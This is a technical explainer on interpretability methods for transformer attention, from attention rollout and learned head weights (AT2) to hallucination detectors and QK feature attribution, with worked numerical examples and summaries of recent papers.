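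A vector's length doesn't depend on its direction, so contributions of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both have length 3 even though they cancel out. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers don't use. And the measure covers only one attention layer, so the vector at a position may still come mostly from words at other positions.

### Following attention back through the layers

To deal with mixing between layers, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout. It averages the weights of all heads in a layer into one table W, then combines W equally with the identity matrix I, because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward:

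Â = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Multiplying these tables from the last layer back to the first gives each input token's share:

Rollout = Â_L … Â₂ Â₁

For example, suppose that a two-layer decoder processes "keys to cabinet", with one token per word. The weights, listed in the order of the words, are:

| Layer and position | Weights | Combined with the identity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "keys" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
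| Layer 1, "to" | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.45, 0.55, 0) |
| Layer 1, "cabinet" | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) |
| Layer 2, "cabinet" | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.4, 0.55) |

In layer 2, "cabinet" gives eight times as much weight to "to" as to "keys". But "to" had already taken in information from "keys" in layer 1. The share of "keys" in the final vector at "cabinet" is

0.05 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.45 + 0.55 · 0.05 ≈ 0.26

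and the share of "to" is

0.05 · 0 + 0.4 · 0.55 + 0.55 · 0.05 ≈ 0.25

Each product corresponds to one path through the network. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) also describes the products this way. By this measure, "keys" matters slightly more than "to".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each token in turn, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking of tokens with the attention ranking. They also tested attention flow, which treats weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token. The table gives average rank correlations.

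| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the upper layers, rollout and flow were both much better than raw weights, but the raw weights of the first layer, where each position still represents its own word, did almost as well as rollout through all six layers. On a DistilBERT model for film reviews, every method's correlation with gradients was below 0.15. Flow is also slow, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

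Neither test model had a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a decoder both methods favour early tokens, so they recommend first correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. If every head in a decoder divides its weight evenly over the available tokens, rollout from the last position of a three-token text gives the first token 32% of the total and the second 24% after two layers. After 12 layers, the first token has 94%, although no head gives it more weight than the other available tokens. Attention sinks would make this bias worse.

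### Including the effect on the output

Rollout gives the same result whichever output one wants to explain. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) also objects that rollout can't distinguish evidence for an output from evidence against it. Gradients can help with both problems. If α is an attention weight and y is an output score, then α · ∂y/∂α estimates how much y would fall if α were zero and nothing else changed.

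Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, start from a formula by Barkan and colleagues that averages this product over all heads and layers but sets negative derivatives to zero:

M = average of A ⊙ max(0, ∂y/∂A)

where A is a head's table of weights. Suppose that a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, with derivatives of −1 and 3. The raw weights favour the first token, but the formula gives it 0 and the second token 0.6.

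Eggen and colleagues then use these products to calculate Shapley values, which average a token's contribution over all possible combinations of tokens. In one version, the value of a combination is the sum of its tokens' products. Each token's Shapley value then equals its product, so the Shapley calculation adds nothing.

Chefer and colleagues use relevance propagation to estimate how much of the output score passes through each attention weight. They multiply this relevance R by the derivative and then combine the layers as rollout does. Their table for one layer is

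I + average over heads of max(0, ∂y/∂A ⊙ R)

This method accounts for the feed-forward layers and for differences between heads. It still discards evidence against an output, and a derivative can be near zero where the output has levelled off. The text benchmark measured whether the method highlighted passages that people had marked as reasons for a decision, so it tested plausibility more than faithfulness.

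Gradient-weighted attention improves on raw attention, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), but it is harder to apply to text generation because a decoder needs a separate attribution for every token it generates.

Relevance propagation has outperformed plain gradients in tests on recent language models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which a model had chosen a wrong token, and masked the highest-ranked input tokens until the model's top choice changed. Rankings from two forms of relevance propagation changed the choice in all 60 cases, while gradient rankings failed in some. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), attention-based methods and integrated gradients both often had low or negative faithfulness scores, but the developers of a competing method made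 this comparison.

### Learning how much each head should count

A correction can also be fitted to ablations instead of derived from the architecture. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces a version called AT2, which aims to identify the parts of a prompt that influenced a generated sentence. A part is influential if removing it would make that sentence less likely.

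For each head, AT2 adds up the attention from the generated sentence to a source, which can be a token or a longer passage, and averages it over the tokens of the sentence. If aₕ(s) is this amount for head h and source s, the source's score is

τ(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s)

where the sum covers every head in every layer. The coefficients θₕ are the only learned parameters, one per head, which makes 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. Plain averaging is the special case in which they are all equal, and training starts there.

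To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues collected 2,000 examples and ran 32 ablations on each. In each ablation, they blocked all attention to about half of the source tokens, chosen at random, and recorded the probability that the model would still generate the original sentence. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the log-odds of this probability. This takes 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once.

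Two metrics measure how good the scores are. The *top-k drop* is how far the log-probability of the sentence falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests the whole set of scores. It is the rank correlation, over many random ablations, between the actual probability of the sentence and the total score of the remaining sources.

Suppose that sources A, B and C have scores of 4, 1 and 0, and the sentence has a probability of 0.6 with all three present:

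| Removed | Total score of the rest | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 0.4 |

The top-1 drop is ln 0.6 − ln 0.1 = 1.79. The scores correctly rank removing A as the most damaging but put B and C in the wrong order, so the LDS over these three ablations is 0.5.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also used it to trace the final answers of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model to its earlier reasoning. AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and gradients on both metrics. It did about as well as direct ablation, which repeatedly removes random parts of a prompt and uses the results to fit scores for that prompt. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked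 for whole sentences.

AT2 took less than half the time of one run of the model, even when it had to recompute the attention weights because FlashAttention hadn't stored them. It was more than eight times as fast as the backward pass that a gradient requires. Direct ablation needed at least 32 runs per response for similar quality, so AT2 takes less total time, including training, after about 2,000 responses.

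They also used AT2 to improve answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that each come with several passages, only two of which are relevant. They learned the coefficients from HotpotQA's training questions, then kept the passages with the highest scores and had the model answer again. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than selecting passages by averaged attention or by 32 direct ablations. AT2 probably did better than direct ablation because 32 random removals give noisy scores for a single prompt, whereas AT2 pools the ablations from all its training examples.

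### Why averaging fails

In one of AT2's test cases, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about an American football match by listing field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to these three numbers in the match report, while two other heads attended to unrelated words. Averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

For example, suppose that nine heads each give a comma a weight of 0.10 and the number "21" a weight of 0.01, while a tenth gives them 0.01 and 0.80. The average is 0.091 for the comma and 0.089 for "21", so the comma ranks higher. If AT2 learns coefficients of 0 for the nine heads and 1 for the tenth, the scores become 0.01 for the comma and 0.80 for "21".

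The coefficients can also partly correct for differences in value length, since a head whose outputs are usually short can get a small coefficient. But AT2 can't correct for one token's unusually short value vector within an otherwise useful head. A large coefficient also doesn't prove that the head carried the information, because the weights of a head that merely attends to the same tokens would predict the effects of the ablations just as well.

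In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to models that reason about images. They learned one coefficient per head to predict the effect of masking regions of an image, again from 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each. The table gives average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
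|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

A drop of 1.00 means that the probability falls to 37% of its original value, and a drop of 0.29 means it falls to 75%. Random scores reach a surprisingly high LDS of 0.31, probably because they are all positive, so their total rises with the number of regions left in the image, as does the probability of the original text. Averaged attention reaches 0.40, which is only slightly better than random scores.

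The learned coefficients transferred less well between tasks than AT2's did. Coefficients learned from mathematics problems scored 0.72 on other mathematics problems but 0.54 on documents. They were also less reliable when the model was making a mistake, which is when someone looking for the source of an error would most need the scores. Kang and colleagues trained only on cases with correct final answers. When the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, the predicted effects began to match the real ones less well about a fifth of the way through.

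### What does "faithful" mean when ablation is the standard?

AT2's scores are faithful in the sense that they predict what happens when the model can no longer attend to certain tokens, but they don't describe the computation that produced the answer. AT2's designers list two further limits. Adding up separate scores ignores interactions between tokens. Attention also contributes to the predictions for all possible next tokens, not just the one the model generated. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both, and AT2 can't separate the evidence for each word.

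Repeated information is an example of an interaction. Suppose that a text states a fact twice, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 if it has either copy and 0.1 if it has neither. Deleting one copy leaves the probability at 0.9, so by that test neither copy matters. If each copy is instead deleted at random half the time, losing one lowers the probability by 0.8 when the other is also missing, which is half of the cases. A linear model fitted to these probabilities therefore gives each copy a score of 0.4. Both results come from ablation, but the first measures a copy's effect only when the other is present, while the second averages over cases with and without the other.

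In the Guide Labs report *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define scores as faithful if they predict the effects of interventions and if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. AT2's metrics test only the first condition, and ordinary training doesn't include texts with half of the tokens blocked.

Madsen and colleagues therefore trained their own model, Steerling-8B, on texts with randomly masked tokens, so that a missing token is a familiar input. Training on masked text makes ablations easier to interpret, but it requires a new model. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

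AT2 also needs attention weights. Its three test models compute them in every layer, but most layers of a hybrid model such as Kimi K3 have none.

### More attention without better predictions

AT2 shows that attention weights can help predict the effect of removing a token, but this doesn't mean that giving a token more attention makes it more useful. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether more attention has this effect on articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they call function tokens. They suspected that these tokens help pass information along a text.

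Some of their results supported this. In OPT-1.3B, a model from 2022, replacing prepositions usually lowered the probability of a later word more than replacing the same number of content words. Inserting commas at clause boundaries lowered the probability less than inserting random words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, commas lowered it by 0.007 and random words by 0.029. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the random words were inserted at random places instead of clause boundaries.

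They then raised the attention to function tokens directly, by adding a constant δ to their scores before the softmax, in every head and layer:

s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + δ if token j is a function token, and s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ otherwise

With δ = 2, a function token's weight grows by a factor of 7.4 relative to non-function tokens. But function tokens also compete with one another, and their average attention rose by only 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement, and Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 percentage points on the study's measure. OPT-1.3B had a net change of about zero, improving by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and getting worse by 0.3 points at distances of 40 to 90.

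Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens help through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive. The evidence is limited. They ran the two Llama models with only two random seeds each, and none of their models had more than 3.2 billion parameters. They also confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, so the rise may have been smaller at the distances where they found no benefit.

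A further test placed four similar facts in a text and measured how often the model ranked the right name above the three wrong ones. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B 58.5%. This is what one would expect if fading attention limited retrieval, because attention fades less with distance in OPT-1.3B, but Dangal and Shakya say it is the opposite. A better argument for their view that fading attention does not limit retrieval is that both models retrieved more facts at longer distances, even though average attention fell. Even this is uncertain, because changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

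Like averaged attention, the intervention has the weakness of treating all heads alike. It may have disturbed heads that were already working well, and it doesn't show what would happen if only the relevant heads attended more strongly. Its result is also compatible with AT2's, because blocking a token can remove information the model needs, while extra attention to a token the model already uses may add nothing.

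### Detecting unsupported statements

A model can draw on the right paragraph and still get a fact wrong, so a source that influenced a statement doesn't necessarily support it. Some researchers therefore use attention weights to predict whether the source text supports a statement, without trying to identify which tokens mattered.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that models make more unsupported statements when they attend less to the source and more to what they have already written. For each head, they calculated a lookback ratio:

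LR = A_source / (A_source + A_new)

where A_source is the average weight per source token and A_new the average per generated token. For example, if 1,000 source tokens share a weight of 0.6 and 50 generated tokens share 0.4, the averages are 0.0006 and 0.008, and the ratio is 0.07. A low ratio can therefore occur even when most of the weight is on the source.

The detector is a logistic regression on the ratios of all 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat. It was trained on the model's own summaries and answers, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported passages. The table compares it with a similar classifier that uses the residual stream in layer 28. The scores are AUROC, the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random supported passage above a random unsupported one, so guessing gives 50. Each cell shows the score for training on answers, then the score for training on summaries.

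| Test | Lookback Lens | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages, same task | 91.2, 88.8 | 91.4, 83.3 |
| Marked passages, other task | 85.3, 82.0 | 83.6, 84.7 |
| Stretches of 8 tokens, same task | 87.1, 85.3 | 97.3, 95.2 |
| Stretches of 8 tokens, other task | 66.1, 66.0 | 57.7, 58.8 |

The last two rows are closer to real use, where nobody has marked the passages in advance. In those rows, the residual stream was much better on the task used in training, and the Lookback Lens was better on a new task, though its score of 66 is still weak.

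Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to guide the model's writing. The model generated eight versions of the next eight tokens and kept the one the detector rated most likely to be supported. This raised the share of correct summaries of BBC articles from 49.0% to 58.6%. Using a text classifier trained on about 731,000 labelled examples instead gave 59.0%, but the Lookback Lens was trained on only 1,000 summaries. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) points out that the detector is less practical for long outputs such as programs, because it works best with the weights of all heads in all layers.

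A detector for one model doesn't carry over directly to another. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same unsupported token, the correlation between heads with the same layer and number was 0.04. This is unsurprising because head numbers are arbitrary. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their blocks of the output matrix, doesn't change the model's output.

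Their detector, LEMON, gives the same result however the heads in a layer are numbered. It treats the text as a network of tokens linked by attention weights and also uses the probabilities the model gave the tokens. They tested it on 16 language models and six data sets, always on models left out of its training. It beat the best earlier method by up to 14 AUROC points, both at finding unsupported statements and at detecting jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce forbidden content. It added less than 8% to generation time. Because LEMON also uses token probabilities, its scores don't show how much of the signal comes from attention alone.

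## Can we explain why a head attends where it does?

Ablations can show that a model relies on a token, but not why its heads attend to it. Several recent methods trace an attention score back to the information at the two positions involved.

When a text first mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and then breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied such predictions with attribution graphs. The nodes of a graph are mostly the features active on one prompt, and the edges measure how much one feature contributes to another or to the output. To keep these contributions linear, they froze the attention weights at the values the model computed. Their graph for this prompt has an edge from "Sally" features to the output "Sally", which shows that the model copied the name. Because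 the attention weights were frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to the name.

Ameisen and colleagues found that this gap makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. For a multiple-choice question, for example, a graph connects option B to the answer "B" but doesn't show how the model chose B. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues write that the core remaining problem in understanding attention is how attention patterns form.

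### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address the problem with a method called QK attribution. An attention score depends on the residual streams at two positions and on the head's QK map, G = W_QᵀW_K. A sparse autoencoder can write each residual stream as a sum of features:

xᵢ = Σₐ fₐ(i) dₐ + b + εᵢ

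Here dₐ is the direction of feature a, fₐ(i) is its activation at position i, b is a constant bias, and εᵢ is the error, the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Substituting this sum for both xᵢ and xⱼ gives

√dₖ · sᵢⱼ = Σₐ Σ_c fₐ(i) f_c(j) (dₐᵀ G d_c) + terms containing b or ε

Each term in the double sum pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature. The terms add up exactly to the attention score, so a researcher can sort them by size and read the feature labels on the largest ones. If 100 features are active at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms.

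If the aunt in the example is called "Mary Sue" and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", Claude predicts "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two matches between the second "Mary" and "Sue". One pairs a "Mary" feature with a "token after Mary" feature, and the other pairs features for the name of an aunt or uncle. The table below uses invented numbers to show how such matches add up.

| Query feature at the second "Mary" | Key feature at "Sue" | Activations | dₐᵀ G d_c | Contribution |
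|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Token after "Mary" | 3 · 2 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| "Mary" | Name of an aunt or uncle | 3 · 4 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Token after "Mary" | 2 · 2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Name of an aunt or uncle | 2 · 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

The total for "Sue" is 10.8. Suppose the first "Mary" also has the aunt-or-uncle feature with an activation of 4, but not the "token after Mary" feature. Its total is 1.2 + 4.0 = 5.2, which is 5.6 less than the total for "Sue". The match between the two aunt-or-uncle features adds 4.0 at both positions, so it can explain why the head attends more to either token than to "Whenever", but not why it attends more to "Sue" than to the first "Mary".

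QK attribution explains attention scores, but it does not directly explain attention weights, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every position the head can attend to. Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions to the score at each position, but they still have to compare positions by hand to find out why a head did not attend somewhere else.

### Which heads carried the information?

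A model has many heads, and most of them may be irrelevant to a given prediction. To find the relevant ones, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much of each edge in the attribution graph runs through each head. For an edge from feature c at position j to feature a at position i in the next layer, this *head loading* is

loadingₕ = f_c(j) fₐ(i) · (dₐᵀ W_Oʰ W_Vʰ d_c) · αᵢⱼʰ

The bracket measures how strongly the head's OV map turns feature c into feature a. If both activations are 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 and a bracket of 0.1 has a loading of 0.09. Another head with a weight of 0.3 and a bracket of 2 has a loading of 0.6, which is almost seven times as large even though its attention weight is a third of the first head's.

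Head loadings would be hard to compute for an edge that spans several layers. At each layer with 32 heads, information can pass through any head or bypass them all in the residual stream. Three layers therefore allow 33³ = 35,937 routes, not counting the different positions along the way. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. However, the effects of feed-forward parts are no longer linear in these graphs, so an edge may hold only for the prompt being studied.

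### From "Aunt" to "Sally"

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the name from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their scores came partly from features that match any name and partly from features that match the names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads attended from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it, which supplied the information that Sally is an aunt. Most of the score that the method could explain for these earlier heads came from matching a first name with a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr", even though they looked like ordinary previous-token heads.

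Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads compute their attention scores. The heads could still copy the same information from "Sally" if they attended to it. When the features were absent, Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This is good evidence that the features affected the answer through attention.

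The intervention had to cover roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but freezing the attention weights of all other heads cut the number needed by more than half. Kamath and colleagues suspect that without freezing, later heads compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves, much like the backup name movers in GPT-2.

A behaviour may also be spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer and let each of the replacement's features use a mixture of heads. When they limited each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce the layer equally well.

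### How Claude picks option B

In one multiple-choice prompt, Claude had to say when the Second World War ended, and option B was 1945. Heads at the end of the prompt matched a signal that a multiple-choice answer was needed with "correct answer" features at option B. The query-side bias also matched these features, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in other contexts too. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features in the keys of option B and strengthened them in the keys of A or C, Claude's answer changed.

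This explains how Claude finds the option it has marked as correct, but not how it determines that 1945 is correct. Features for the year and for the end of the war seem to combine, but the inputs from other tokens are hidden in the error terms. These terms have no labels, and the graph can't show where they came from.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) tested the same kind of head on 129 questions and found that feature pairs can also suppress attention. When a question followed a statement of harmful intent, a refusal feature in the query interacted negatively with harm-related features in the keys, which could lower attention to the correct option. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs.

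### Heads that check whether a banana is yellow

Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that two groups of heads compare the stated colour with "banana" directly. They had expected Claude to recall the colour of bananas first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

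In both groups, the query comes from the colour and the key from "banana". In the concordance heads, pairing yellow with banana raises the score and pairing red with banana lowers it. In the discordance heads, these effects are reversed. When a concordance head attends to "banana", its output indicates that the property is plausible, whereas a discordance head's output indicates that the statement is wrong. Strong attention from the colour to "banana" can therefore support either answer, and a heat map that averages over heads could hide the difference.

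To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed the queries of these heads on the yellow banana prompt, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and Claude's answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head from either group could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads, perhaps because several checks have to succeed before Claude accepts a statement.

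The same heads helped check "18+5=23". At "23", features for numbers five apart interacted with the "5". Replacing the 5 with a 6 reversed the signs of the interaction in both groups. Kamath and colleagues again saw no clear sign that Claude calculated the sum and then compared it with 23. They have examined only a few such statements, so it is unclear what other kinds of error these heads can detect.

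### What heads match in ordinary text

With HeadVis, Luger and colleagues also applied QK attribution to ordinary text. One head attended from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". The largest contributions came from a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as an induction head would, but its QK map made it match by rhyme instead of by identical tokens.

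A head that selects multiple-choice answers was found to have a broader function: in other texts, it matched features that mark some content as relevant with features for being about to produce that content. The relevance features point in nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. A list of feature pairs can therefore make a head's behaviour look more varied than it is. Luger and colleagues think this head has a single function, but they are not sure, because they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

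Another head attended to whatever did not belong. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

The head's parameters show how it does this. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have slightly similar vectors, with an average cosine of 0.17. The head's matrices reverse this relation. After subtracting the average query and the average key, Luger and colleagues found a cosine of −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and about 0 for foreign cities. The country's own cities therefore get lower scores, so the foreign city receives more attention.

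In ordinary text, the pattern was less clear. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at "a", and the later head matched one of these features with an "Ivory Coast" feature. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Replacing it with each of 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27. The rule about places that don't belong therefore explains why attention is so low for Zambia, but not why it is so much higher for Ivory Coast than for most other countries.

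### Comparing matches with mismatches

A sparse autoencoder is expensive to train and leaves errors. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without one by comparing keys that match a query in one respect with keys that don't. They calculate

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

where q kᵀ is the table of all products between a component of the query and a component of the key. Suppose that a query about fruit is (2, 1), that the average key of a fruit is (3, 1), and that the average key of other words is (0, 1). The result is

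ΔC = (2, 1)ᵀ (3, 1) − (2, 1)ᵀ (0, 1) = [6, 0; 3, 0]

The second component of the keys has dropped out because it doesn't distinguish fruit from other words. A singular value decomposition then splits ΔC into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, and shows how many pairs the feature needs.

Lee and colleagues examined heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that pick out the members of a category from a list, and found that each category needed only one pair of directions. The method may partly explain this result, because ΔC has a rank of about 1 whenever all queries about fruit are nearly the same vector, whatever the keys are. Their intervention is better evidence. When they swapped the category components of two keys, such as those of a fruit and an animal, much of the attention moved from one word to the other. Swapping random components had far less effect.

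In another experiment, the prompts put nine objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the right box by the object's place in the list or by the word "jam". The place in the list took up 2 or 3 of the head's dimensions, and the word took up 9 or 10. Swapping either feature moved some attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. The method can also calculate how much each feature contributes to an attention score and how much of the score neither explains. But a researcher has to know in advance which feature to look for. In tests with artificial data, the method also failed to separate features once they needed more dimensions than the head had.

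### Using the head's own directions

Singular value decomposition can also split the QK map itself, with no need for examples of a feature:

G = Σᵣ σᵣ uᵣ vᵣᵀ

√dₖ · sᵢⱼ = Σᵣ σᵣ (xᵢ · uᵣ)(vᵣ · xⱼ)

Each term of the decomposition compares one direction on the query side with one on the key side. A head with 64-component keys has at most 64 such terms, far fewer than the number of possible feature pairs. The decomposition is mathematically convenient, but its terms may not correspond to anything the model represents.

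In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) examined when this alignment occurs. They trained a small model in which a head had to attend whenever one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the head's QK map had a single large singular value, and the corresponding pair of singular vectors matched the two features. They prove that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. When they made the features about as uneven as those in GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75.

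The true features of a real language model are unknown, so the match between singular vectors and features was tested indirectly. If they match, a few terms should account for most of a head's preference for a token, measured as the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. In Pythia-160M, on the task of choosing between two names, one to four terms were typically enough to reach this difference. Randomly rotating the singular vectors made the contributions much less concentrated. The count may be too low, because it can stop after a few large positive terms and leave out negative terms that partly cancel them.

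*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits a model's matrices into many small units. Deleting one query-side unit in a selected head moved attention sharply to the first token. Another approach is to retrain a model so that there is less attention to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), a retrained GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than the ordinary model to account for 90% of the attribution.

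### Why one position wins over another

Competition between positions for attention can determine what a head does. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from feature pairs in GPT-2 small. Some have the form "if a Canadian city came earlier and the current word is 'speaks', promote 'English'". Others describe a distractor, such as "Montreal", which draws attention away from the other city and so suppresses "English". They found distractors for over a quarter of the features they studied in the first layer. Texts that activate a feature wouldn't reveal such a rule, because the feature is inactive when the distractor is present.

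Franco, Loughridge and Crovella subtract the average score of the other tokens, which accounts only roughly for competition between tokens. Suppose that two tokens have a score of 6 and eight others have a score of 0. Each of the two scores 5.3 above the average of the other nine and gets just under half of the weight. If one of them falls to 0, the other's lead over the average rises only to 6, but its weight rises to 98%.

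ACC++, the method Franco and colleagues used to trace a separate circuit for each prompt, works with the attention weight, whereas an earlier version used only the scores. It estimates how much each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction of the head contributes to the weight. It then removes the combinations one by one, starting with the largest, and recomputes the softmax each time until the weight falls below a threshold. On the task with two names, ACC++ reduced the average circuit from the earlier version's 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

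ACC++ also handles rotary position encoding (RoPE), which the formula for QK attribution leaves out. With RoPE, the same pair of features can raise the score at one distance and lower it at another. ACC++ applies RoPE's rotations to the vectors at the two positions, so each head again has a single QK map. A feature then corresponds to a different rotated vector at each position, which may make the directions harder to label. Automatic grading accepted 63% of the labels in GPT-2 small, which doesn't use RoPE, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, which both do. The models also differ in other ways, including size, so RoPE may not be the reason for the lower rates.

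One of these circuits shows how Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The feed-forward part of layer 17 writes a direction at "is" that makes a head in layer 18 attend to "Dallas", and this head brings "Austin" to the end of the text. The direction's automatic label mentions geographic associations. But ACC++ doesn't trace the inputs of feed-forward parts, so it can't explain why layer 17 writes the direction.
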